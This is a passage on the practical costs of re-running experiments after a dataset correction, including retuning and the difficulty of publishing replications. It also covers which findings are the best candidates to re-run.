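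If the corrected data needs new settings, tuning them adds to the work. Journals and conferences also tend to prefer new methods to repeated experiments, so a group might spend months confirming that a correction made no difference and then struggle to publish. The best candidates for re-running are therefore findings that many later papers rely on, that come from a single affected dataset, and whose reported lead is small enough that the correction could plausibly erase it.
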